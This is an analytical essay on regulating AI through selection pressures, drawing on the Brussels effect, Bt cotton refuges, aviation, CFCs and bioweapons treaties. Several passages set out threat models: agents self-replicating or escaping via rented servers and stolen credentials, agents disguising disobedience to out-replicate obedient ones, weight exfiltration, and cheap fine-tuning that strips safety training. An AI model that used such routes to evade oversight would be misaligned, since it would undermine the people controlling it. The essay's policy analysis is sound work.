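Competition can also favour regulation. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains how the EU's rules often shape products sold elsewhere. This happens when the market is too large for companies to give up, the authorities are able and willing to enforce strict rules, and the rules protect consumers, who can't move abroad as easily as investors can. Companies must also find it cheaper or easier to make one version for everybody than a separate one for Europe.

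Suppose a developer earns €10 billion a year from a model, including €2 billion in the EU. A new EU rule requires tests and changes that cost €100 million. Leaving the EU would cost €2 billion in sales. Making a separate EU version would cost another €150 million on top of the tests and changes. Selling the modified model everywhere avoids that extra cost but might lose customers in other countries. It is the cheapest option if the lost sales stay below €150 million, or about 2% of the developer's sales outside the EU.

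A rule about how a company trains or tests a model is therefore more likely to spread than a rule about labels. Once a company has tested a model for dangerous abilities, customers in Brazil benefit from the results as much as customers in Belgium. By contrast, the company can switch a label on in one country and off in another at almost no cost.

A strict rule in one country can also lead other governments to adopt it. A company that already meets a strict standard abroad gains if its own government imposes the same standard on competitors that sell only at home, so it may lobby for the kind of law it once opposed. The political scientist David Vogel called a similar pattern the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car emissions, which other American states later adopted. Brazil modelled much of its data protection law on the EU's GDPR.

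It is too early to know how far the AI Act's rules will spread beyond the EU. The EU can't effectively export the Act's high-risk duties before they take effect, and postponing them again would make it riskier for companies to design products around them. Companies can also withhold a product. In 2024, Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because it considered the regulatory environment too unpredictable. That option becomes less attractive the more a model's European customers matter to its developer.

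A large market also gives regulators power only over organisations that want to sell in it. An army that builds an AI system for its own use needs no European customers, so this mechanism is weakest for military AI, where Dafoe's is strongest.

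## What earlier technologies show about rules set against strong pressures

Governments have often tried to regulate technologies that companies or armies badly wanted, with mixed results. The closest parallel to AI may be a case involving a cotton pest, because regulators tried to slow an evolutionary process that nobody controlled.

### Slowing evolution in a cotton field

The pink bollworm is a moth whose larvae eat cotton seeds from inside the boll, where insecticide sprays barely reach them. Since 1996, American farmers have been able to plant Bt cotton, which carries genes from a soil bacterium and makes proteins that kill the larvae. A few larvae have mutations that let them survive. If every field held only Bt cotton, these survivors would mate only with each other, and resistance would spread quickly.

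The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore made farmers grow some ordinary cotton nearby as a refuge, where larvae without the mutations also survive. Carrière, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Governing evolution*, explain that refuges work best when resistance is recessive, so that an insect needs a copy of a resistance gene from each parent to survive. When a resistant moth mates with an ordinary one from the refuge, their offspring get only one copy and die on Bt cotton.

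The size of the refuge matters a great deal. Let *q* be the share of gene copies that are resistant, and *f* the share of the cotton that is ordinary. All larvae survive in the refuge, but in the Bt fields only those with two resistant copies do, which is a share of *q*². In the next generation, the resistant share is:

q′ = (fq + (1 − f)q²) / (f + (1 − f)q²)

If one in a thousand copies of the gene confers resistance at the start, a 5% refuge delays the point at which a quarter of larvae can survive on Bt cotton for about 60 generations, or 12 years at five generations a year. With a 25% refuge it takes about 340 generations, or 68 years, and with no refuge it takes one generation. The formula assumes that moths from all the fields mix freely and that resistance has no disadvantages for the insect.

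Three countries ran something like this experiment. The table draws on *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023), and the EPA's minimum comes from *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*.

| | Refuge the rules required | Ordinary cotton grown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | At least 5% | Over 25% each year, 1996–2005 | No loss of control |
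| India | At least 20% | 6% in 2019 | Widespread resistance by 2015 |
| Yangtze valley, China | None | 13% on average, 2007–2009, then more | Slight resistance, then recovery |

In Arizona, between 70% and 100% of Bt fields complied with the refuge rule, depending on the region. Farmers grew far more ordinary cotton than the rule required, so their own reasons for growing it probably explain some of the compliance. From 2006 the EPA let them stop planting refuges while an eradication programme released huge numbers of sterile moths. In 2018 the US government declared the pink bollworm eradicated from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States.

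India's written rule was stricter, but the country had more than seven million cotton farmers, and seed companies did not have to report whether farmers planted the refuge seed that came with the Bt seed. Most farmers did not plant it, and unapproved seed usually came without any. Researchers found resistance to Bt cotton in insects collected in Gujarat in 2008, and by 2015 resistance was widespread even to a newer cotton that made two Bt proteins.

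China recovered without a refuge rule. Around 2010, farmers began switching to second-generation hybrid seed because it was cheaper and yielded more. About a quarter of the plants grown from this seed are ordinary cotton, so they were planting refuges without meaning to.

Fabrick and colleagues found that resistance involved the same genes in insects from all three countries, and concluded that management explained the different outcomes. Their finding makes it less likely that resistance evolved more easily in Indian insects because of their genes. It does not rule this out, since versions of those genes that confer resistance could have been more common in India from the start.

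In the United States, the EPA requires seed companies to check on farmers and refuse to sell to those who repeatedly break the rules, but a farmer barred by one company can buy from another. Carrière and colleagues report that compliance was poor in many American regions and that resistance followed. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) counts 73 cases worldwide, each one a pest's response to one Bt protein in one country. Resistance had reduced the crops' effectiveness in 3 cases by 2005 and in 26 by 2020, while in 30 cases the pest was as susceptible as before. Where refuges work, they slow the evolution of resistance but do not stop it.

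India's enforcement problem has since grown. An industry-backed study estimated that farmers grew unapproved herbicide-tolerant cotton on 24% to 30% of the country's cotton area in 2025–26, according to Hindustan Times' *Why unapproved HTBt cotton production is spreading across India*. The estimate may be too high, because the researchers sampled districts they had picked as hotspots, as Financial Express' *Up to 30% of India's cotton area under 'illegal' GM hybrids* notes. But farmers have a clear incentive to grow this cotton, because weeding an acre by hand costs at least 12,000 rupees and spraying it costs about 800.

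The EPA had no control over the bollworm's design, but it slowed the insect's evolution by regulating a few seed companies that could influence farmers. This is strong evidence that institutions can regulate a selection process that nobody directs. India's experience is equally strong evidence that a rule may achieve very little without inspection.

### Safer flying and scarcer nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to answer Hendrycks's claim that competition favours dangerous AI. Both technologies became safer even though they developed under economic and national rivalry.

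Air travel has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Boudry and Friederich credit better engineering and regulation, but also customers, who avoid airlines they think are unsafe. Security failures revealed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am.

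Passengers can't inspect an aircraft, though, so their preference for safety influences airlines only if somebody finds out why planes crash and tells everyone. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake, and United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's. In 1976 the American government set one up. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

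Competition can still make flying more dangerous. Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus jet, so it updated its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The update included software that could push the nose down, which contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Regulators let the plane keep flying for more than four months after the first crash. After the second, they grounded it worldwide, and the United States kept it grounded for 20 months.

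Boudry and Friederich correctly point out that nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, even counting its accidents, although early critics expected rival companies to build cheap reactors and neglect safety. But this record is a poor test of how competition affects safety, because many reactors belonged to state companies or regulated monopolies, and regulation made new ones so expensive that competition kept shrinking.

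In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) says that safety oversight raised the cost of building a nuclear plant in the United States tenfold. That probably gives regulators too much of the blame, because high interest rates and one-off designs also raised costs. More usefully, he explains that until about 1970 nuclear plants got cheaper as companies built more of them, like most technologies. Then construction slowed, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely, and costs rose. Costs rose much more gradually in France, which kept building plants.

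Korzekwa also explains that a safety regulator may be too strict because it takes the blame if it approves something harmful but gets little credit for approving something useful. He estimates that some countries' restrictions on nuclear power cost them tens of billions of dollars a year and led to thousands of deaths, since the alternative was often coal. So if a regulator made AI safe mainly by making it scarce, its safety record would look excellent but leave out most of the benefits people had lost.

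### Ozone and anthrax

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers resisted controls for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which first required them to halve their use of CFCs and later to end it.

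Several things made the Montreal Protocol easier to keep than most treaties. A few chemical companies produced most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so a country gained little by refusing to join. Poorer countries received money and extra time to comply. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and use of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

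Atmospheric measurements also provided a check that did not depend on government reports. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

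The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids countries to develop or stockpile germs as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the government in Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

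Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating too. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969 but had no way to prove that to a suspicious rival. Inspection can help a country show that it is complying, as well as expose violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does have inspectors, and by 2023 they had verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Inspection still does not guarantee compliance, as Syria hid some of its stock and used it.

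### Technologies that people gave up

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, and he had used forged ethics documents. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a crime.

No one else has announced the birth of a gene-edited baby since. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, finds it notable that countries have held back from editing human genes without formally agreeing to, although editing might make them more competitive. But the pressure to edit has been fairly weak. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one, and any competitive advantage would take at least 20 years to arrive. The world also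 learned about the twins largely because the scientist who edited their genes wanted it to.

Japan's firearms are a more famous but less reliable example. In the popular version, which owes a lot to Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Japanese warriors who had used guns on a massive scale in the 1500s went back to the sword. The government did restrict gunmaking, and in the 1680s it ordered villages to register their guns or hand them over. But lords kept their arsenals, and farmers kept guns to drive off boar and deer. Some historians think there were more guns in the villages than in the samurai's armouries. War largely ended, and with it the pressure to build better weapons. When that pressure came back, the guns came back too, as Dafoe's theory would predict.

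Collections of such cases therefore need careful reading. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, lists a "250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The essay also attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, though poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. Other entries are more impressive. For instance, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

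Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more analysis. Grace describes her own list as guesses. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated (nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) separately from a longer list of cases that the group considers only plausible, including CFCs and human genetic engineering.

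The cases in all these lists were chosen for their outcome. For the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts researchers brainstorm, ask around and search the literature for cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others. This is a sensible way to show that restraint happens, but it can't show how often, because nobody is listing the technologies that went ahead. The lists may also undercount restraint. Maas argues that people remember terrible weapons and failed treaties but largely forget weapons that nobody built.

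A bigger problem is that some of the temptations may have been small. Limiting global warming through geoengineering could be worth trillions of dollars a year, but no company could collect most of that money. Korzekwa says that uncertainty about who stood to gain is the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation. He expected the profits from AI to be easier to capture, and companies' current spending on it suggests they agree.

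### How AI compares

Five conditions recur in these cases: whether others can see a breach, whether producers are few, whether a substitute exists, whether the harm falls on the user, and whether there is time to learn from accidents. The table omits Japan because the pressure there was too weak to test a rule.

| Case | Visible breach | Few producers | Substitute | Harm falls on user | Time to learn | Did the rule hold? |
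|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bt cotton, Arizona | Mostly | Yes, of seed | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Bt cotton, India | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Aviation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, at high cost |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Editing embryos | After birth | No | Mostly | No | Yes | One known breach |
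| General-purpose AI | In products | At the frontier | For some traits | Sometimes | Little | |

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, and someone else might fill in a few cells differently. Still, visibility stands out because the two clear failures are the two cases in which nobody could reliably see a breach. One of them failed even though it had few producers. Harm to the user helped in aviation, but the Montreal Protocol succeeded without it.

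AI products are easy to watch once they are on sale, and users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. Developers' internal work is much harder to see. Anyone can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Regulators can count the many specialised chips that frontier training needs, but they learn little from this about how a model behaves. Australia learned of the break-in at its Medicare portal only because OpenAI reported it. Like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and unlike a plane crash, the break-in could have been concealed.

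Frontier AI has only a few developers, much as the CFC industry had only a few producers in 1987, but thousands of people adapt open models, a situation closer to that of cotton farming in India. A regulator can visit every frontier developer but not everyone who adapts an open model. Laufer and colleagues found that people who adapt these models sometimes change the licence too. A rule that required all of them to pass on a safety condition would probably work about as poorly as India's refuge requirement.

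Whether there is a substitute depends on what a regulator wants to remove. A model retrained without a trait such as flattery is a good substitute for the original, and customers may hardly notice the difference. But if the regulator wants to remove general ability itself, nothing else offers the same profit or military advantage. AI also earns money at every stage of development, and Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a technology needed long development and earned nothing along the way.

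AI harms its users in some cases and other people in others. A bank whose chatbot gives wrong answers loses customers and may have to compensate them, so it has good reason to buy a better chatbot. Hugging Face and Services Australia couldn't respond by switching suppliers, because they weren't using the agents that broke into their systems. Flattery is harder to classify because the person it harms may enjoy it, as many smokers enjoy cigarettes.

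AI looks worst in how much time there is to learn from failures. Aviation took half a century to become almost 40 times safer, and aircraft changed slowly enough that a lesson from one crash usually applied to planes flying ten years later. AI developers replace their models every year or so, and a lesson about one model may not apply to the next. But they can make corrections much faster, at least to models on their own servers. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, while Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months.

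### Where the comparison fails

Boudry and Friederich admit that their two examples may make AI's prospects look better than they are. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, and can design safeguards for each. Inspectors worried about nuclear weapons can watch uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. An AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power or seize computing resources, and regulators are unlikely to list every danger in advance. This is Ashby's problem of a regulator with too few responses for the disturbances it faces. Boudry and Friederich reply that a technology with many uses will also face many tests and rules, so people will select it for many desirable traits. That is a fair reason not to expect selfish AI, but it does little to address the risk of people misusing an obedient model.

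They also acknowledge that engineers understand aircraft far better than they understand AI models. They answer, as Boudry does about dogs, that breeders managed without understanding genetics, although some of their potatoes were poisonous. In 1970, American growers lost a promising potato called Lenape after scientists found high levels of toxins in it. But a laboratory can measure a potato's toxins, and the potato can't respond to the test as an AI agent might. An agent can also find a way around a safeguard in an afternoon, while the bollworm took many generations to evolve resistance to Bt cotton.

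The most serious difference may be how much harm a single AI failure could do. Korzekwa notes that the risks of earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount in use, so two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one. If one powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, rules as successful as those on nuclear power would still not be enough. The aviation industry learned from hundreds of fatal crashes, and governments agreed to limit CFCs only after scientists found the hole over Antarctica. The EPA did require refuges before the bollworm became resistant, but it could plan ahead because insects had evolved resistance to sprays for decades and scientists knew what to look for. Nobody has comparable experience with catastrophic AI failures.

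## Where rules can change what is selected

Rules against particular catastrophic AI failures are hard to write without experience of such failures. Rule-makers can instead influence which systems spread, as the refuge requirement influenced which bollworms spread. Rules can change how AI systems get copied, how people modify them, which traits give them an advantage, and how quickly one generation replaces another.

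Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception becomes a disadvantage. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a person would have to approve any step by which an AI system deployed or hosted itself, someone would review modified models and trace their origins, and routine tests would penalize deception. The proposals also include licensing, staged releases and audits.

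Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, compare the present with the years before Covid. They say people already knew every conceivable route by which a new animal disease could reach humans, and stricter rules could have restricted those routes. AI systems could likewise escape control through rented servers, stolen passwords, hacked computers or published parameters. Regulators can address each of these routes without forecasting what the systems would do after escaping.

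### Copying

An agent that copies itself needs a computer with suitable chips, and usually an account with a cloud company and a way to pay. Rana and Singh therefore suggest limits that an inspector could check. Agents would not be allowed to acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves unsupervised, and developers would have to run shutdown tests they had specified in advance. Cloud companies could help by identifying the person behind each account, as banks do. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply more than half of the world's cloud computing, so rules for these three companies would cover much of the market.

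Writing in *AI and Ethics* in 2026, Karl Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania proposes limiting how fast software can replicate. He worries about what he calls digital proto-life, software that copies itself, varies and competes without being especially intelligent. His three scenarios involve coding agents that modify themselves, companion chatbots that seek resources, and trading bots that operate through a legal company. The scenarios are exploratory and don't show how likely any of this is, but his main proposal doesn't depend on them.

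The proposal borrows R<sub>0</sub> from epidemiology, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. For software, the equivalent would be the number of copies an agent makes before somebody deletes it. Suppose 100 unauthorised agents each make a copy every five days, and defenders delete each agent after four. Each agent then leaves 0.8 copies on average, so the next generation has 80 members, and the outbreak ends after about 500 agents in all. If defenders take six days, each agent leaves 1.2 copies, and the twentieth generation of copies has about 3,800 members. In this example, deleting agents two days sooner ends the outbreak, whatever the agents' goals are.

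A threshold for replication rates would be hard to apply. A shop that starts 1,000 copies of its customer service agent before Christmas has a very high replication rate and is doing nothing wrong, so the threshold would have to count only unauthorised copies, which are the most likely to go unrecorded. Ulrich also proposes a public registry of vulnerabilities in self-modifying code, containment levels like those of biological laboratories, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under supervision. These might help a little with the counting.

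Restricting the copying of AI systems also affects which systems spread. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds in a formal model that strong enough human control can give aligned systems an advantage even when alignment would otherwise be a disadvantage. But control can also favour systems that only appear aligned to the evaluator, or that replicate through channels people don't control.

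Harsher punishment may not help, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose obedient agents copy themselves at 0.90 of the maximum rate, because obedience takes effort. Inspectors delete 30% of openly disobedient agents in each round, which leaves those agents at 0.70. Agents that disguise their disobedience lose 2% of their copying to the disguise and another 5% to inspectors, which leaves them at 0.93, so they spread fastest. Deleting 90% of the openly disobedient agents would not change that, but catching 9% of the disguised ones instead of 5% would put obedient agents ahead.

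*Robot Evolution*, a 2021 article on robots that reproduce, suggests confining their reproduction to one or a few centres, where people could count the offspring, test them and shut the process down. This suits robots because they have to be built in a factory. Training a frontier model also requires a large data centre, but the finished model is a file that can be copied elsewhere.

Custody of the parameters matters because they are easy to copy and move. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could send it out of the building in a little over two hours. If the operator capped outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the file at ten megabits per second, the transfer would take about nine days, and staff would have a reasonable chance of noticing. The cap would not stop an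 employee from carrying the file out on a drive, or stop agents that can alter the software enforcing it.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer no longer controls a model after publishing its parameters. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that American lawmakers have proposed that developers build in a kill switch, but anyone running a downloaded copy could remove it.

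Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. So when a developer restricts a dangerous ability in its closed model, the public may be able to download an open model with a similar ability and no such restriction a few months later. The estimate is for general capability, and the gap for any particular ability could be longer or shorter.

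A four-month lead is still useful. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, its developer can give it first to the people who maintain that software, so they can repair the worst flaws before attackers have an equivalent. A regulator could also require developers, before releasing an open model, to test it with its safeguards removed, since somebody will remove them after release. Such a rule has to work before publication, and if it fails in one country, people everywhere can get the model.

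### Chips and bans

Chips are easier to control than files because few companies can make the best ones. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon legally offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 that met the data-exchange limit by running at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It did much the same with a newer chip, the H800. The United States banned sales of both to China a year after the original rule, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s.

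This seems to support Lee, who expects bans on particular technologies to fail. Smuggling supports him too. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies have also had more reason to buy from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei and to train models with less computing.

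However, American export controls probably left Chinese developers with fewer and worse chips than they would have bought. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips, and he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. Buyers have also paid smugglers a premium for the chips, which suggests they couldn't easily replace them. Nobody can observe how far ahead Chinese developers would be without the controls.

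Lee is therefore right if a ban fails whenever someone gets around it, but laws against burglary would also fail by that standard. If a ban is meant to make something scarcer or delay its arrival, the chip controls have had some success. It is much less clear that they have made AI safer, because they limit how much computing power a rival has but do nothing to change what its models are like.

The EU has just begun a more direct test of Lee's view. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission used another EU law the same day to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading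 through their services. Asking them is sensible because most people find apps through a few companies. There are no results yet, but the ban will probably reduce casual abuse far more than determined abuse, because someone who runs an open image model at home will escape it.

### Variation

People modify models mainly by fine-tuning them, attaching adapters (small sets of extra parameters) or merging two models, for example by averaging their parameters. Rana and Singh want developers to sign each variant of an agent and to be able to revoke the signature. A cloud company could then refuse to run unsigned variants, and if a signed variant turned out to be dangerous, its developer could revoke the signature to stop it at once on every host that checks signatures. This depends on such hosts and on records of what each variant descends from. Someone with an open model could still run a modified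 version on their own computer without either.

Dangerous modifications can also be cheap. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents to remove much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI can screen what customers submit to its service, as it did with El and Zou's election task, but nobody screens what people do to a model they have downloaded.

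EU rules exempt most model variants. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Fine-tuning usually uses a tiny fraction of that, and merging uses almost none. The exemption keeps oversight manageable, since spending an hour reviewing each of the 1.86 million models in Laufer and colleagues' records would occupy about 1,100 people full-time for a year. But the 20-cent experiment shows that computing is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour.

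A more promising approach is to change what people can do with the original model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the data used to train fairly small models. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, much better than models with safeguards added at the end of training. Filtering is a form of design control, and unlike a licence condition, its effect carries over to every copy. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and a developer can filter only for dangers it has thought of. Filtering out hacking material would also be difficult without making a model worse at programming.

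### What a fine deters

Regulators can also change what is profitable without restricting copying or modification. The EU's main instrument for general-purpose models is Article 101 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. If it has a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is at most €120 million. Breaking the rule to release a model two months early could easily be worth more than that.

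Besides imposing fines, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Suppose the breach also costs the developer half a year of EU sales, and the EU accounts for a fifth of its turnover. The developer would lose another €2 billion, bringing the total at risk to €2.6 billion. With the same 20% chance of getting caught, the expected cost is €520 million. The table gives the chance of getting caught at which the developer would break even.

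| Value of the shortcut | Fine alone | Fine and lost EU sales |
|---|---|---|
| €120 million | 20% | 5% |
| €300 million | 50% | 12% |
| €520 million | 87% | 20% |
| €1 billion | No chance is high enough | 38% |

These sums depend on several assumptions, most of which make the penalty look stronger than it is:

- The Commission imposes the maximum fine.
- The 20% covers the whole process, including proof. Article 101, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces it, requires that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently".
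- Lost sales are a pure loss. If the developer saved half of that €2 billion in costs, the expected penalty would fall from €520 million to €320 million.
- The developer pays at once, and cares only about the average outcome. A cautious board might fear a €2.6 billion loss more than the average suggests.
- The developer keeps whatever it gained from the shortcut.

A company may not have to pay a fine for years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. For a company that expects a 10% annual return on its money, a €600 million fine due in five years is equivalent to paying about €370 million today. But delay may not weaken the fine for a fast-growing company, because the fine grows with the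 company if the Commission uses turnover from the year before its decision, as it does in competition cases.

The most doubtful assumption is that the developer would be fined the maximum. Soares reports that the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, and that Donald Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatening that it would pay "a very big price". That law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, so Google's was less than 3% of the maximum. If the Commission were as lenient with our developer, the fine would be around €15 million and its expected cost €3 million. Nearly all the deterrence would then come from the threat to European sales, provided that threat was credible.

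The chance of getting caught varies widely between breaches. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests for information, which the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent in late August 2026. More than 30 companies received one because they had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office about compliance. Anyone can see that a summary is missing, so detection is almost certain. These companies still had not complied a year after the duty began, which suggests they doubted they would be penalized.

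Other requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, where breaches are much harder to see. The AI Office can ask for documents, run its own evaluations and demand corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 101 also applies to false or misleading answers, which gives a company a reason to answer truthfully. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

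Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wants regulators to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. This is good advice, given the arithmetic above. Doubling the chance of detection from 20% to 40% deters as much as doubling the fine. The AI Office can improve detection by hiring people, whereas raising the fine would require a new law.

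### Liability, insurance and purchasing

Liability lets victims bring a case themselves, whereas a fine depends on a regulator acting. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and people injured by a defective product need not prove that the maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence. That should make unsafe products less profitable even if regulators do not act. But the directive compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws.

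Liability is also weakest for the worst accidents. A developer with €10 billion in assets can lose no more than €10 billion, whether it causes €10 billion of damage or €500 billion. Governments deal with this in nuclear power by making operators carry insurance. If AI developers had to carry it too, insurers would charge careless ones more, so carelessness would raise a developer's costs every year, even without an accident.

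Insurers need records of past losses to set premiums, and they have few for AI. They also rely on claims arriving separately, as house fires usually do, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which suggests they did not yet know what to charge. Compulsory insurance would probably need a public guarantee for losses above some level, and a generous guarantee would remove part of the reason to be careful.

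Governments are large customers too, and can write conditions into their contracts without passing a law. A health ministry could refuse to buy any model that flatters patients in more than 2% of test conversations. Suppliers would train their models to score below 2% on that test. If the ministry uses the same questions every year, scores will keep improving after the models' behaviour has stopped improving. The ministry would do better to draw new questions from real conversations for each test and keep them secret until then.

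### Limits on speed

Slowing development gives every other rule more time to work. If evaluators need three months to find a bad trait and developers replace their models every two months, people will already have moved to a successor that may have inherited the trait. With nine months between models, evaluators can report in time to fix both the model and its successor.

Most proposals for limits measure training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A fixed threshold, such as the EU AI Act's 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, can miss capable models as training becomes more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, a model that needed 10<sup>25</sup> calculations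 when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would need about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> by December 2026, less than a tenth of the threshold. As budgets grow, the threshold also covers more models that are nowhere near the frontier. The Commission can move the threshold, and it can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but only if it knows about the model.

Even a complete freeze on the size of training runs would not stop progress. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train frontier models was growing four to five times a year. Efficiency gains at the rate above multiply the effect of that computing by about 2.8 a year, for a combined growth of nearly 13 times a year. A freeze would leave only the efficiency gains, which on a logarithmic scale are about 40% of the former pace. The figure might be lower, because researchers also need computing to discover more efficient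 methods. It might be higher if developers moved their spare chips to uses the agreement left out, such as letting finished models work on each problem for longer.

Rivals would accept a limit only if they could check that others were following it. Large training runs are hard to hide completely. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations over 90 days would occupy roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a small town. Inspectors can find a site that size from its electricity supply or from satellite images, but they still need to find out what the chips are computing.

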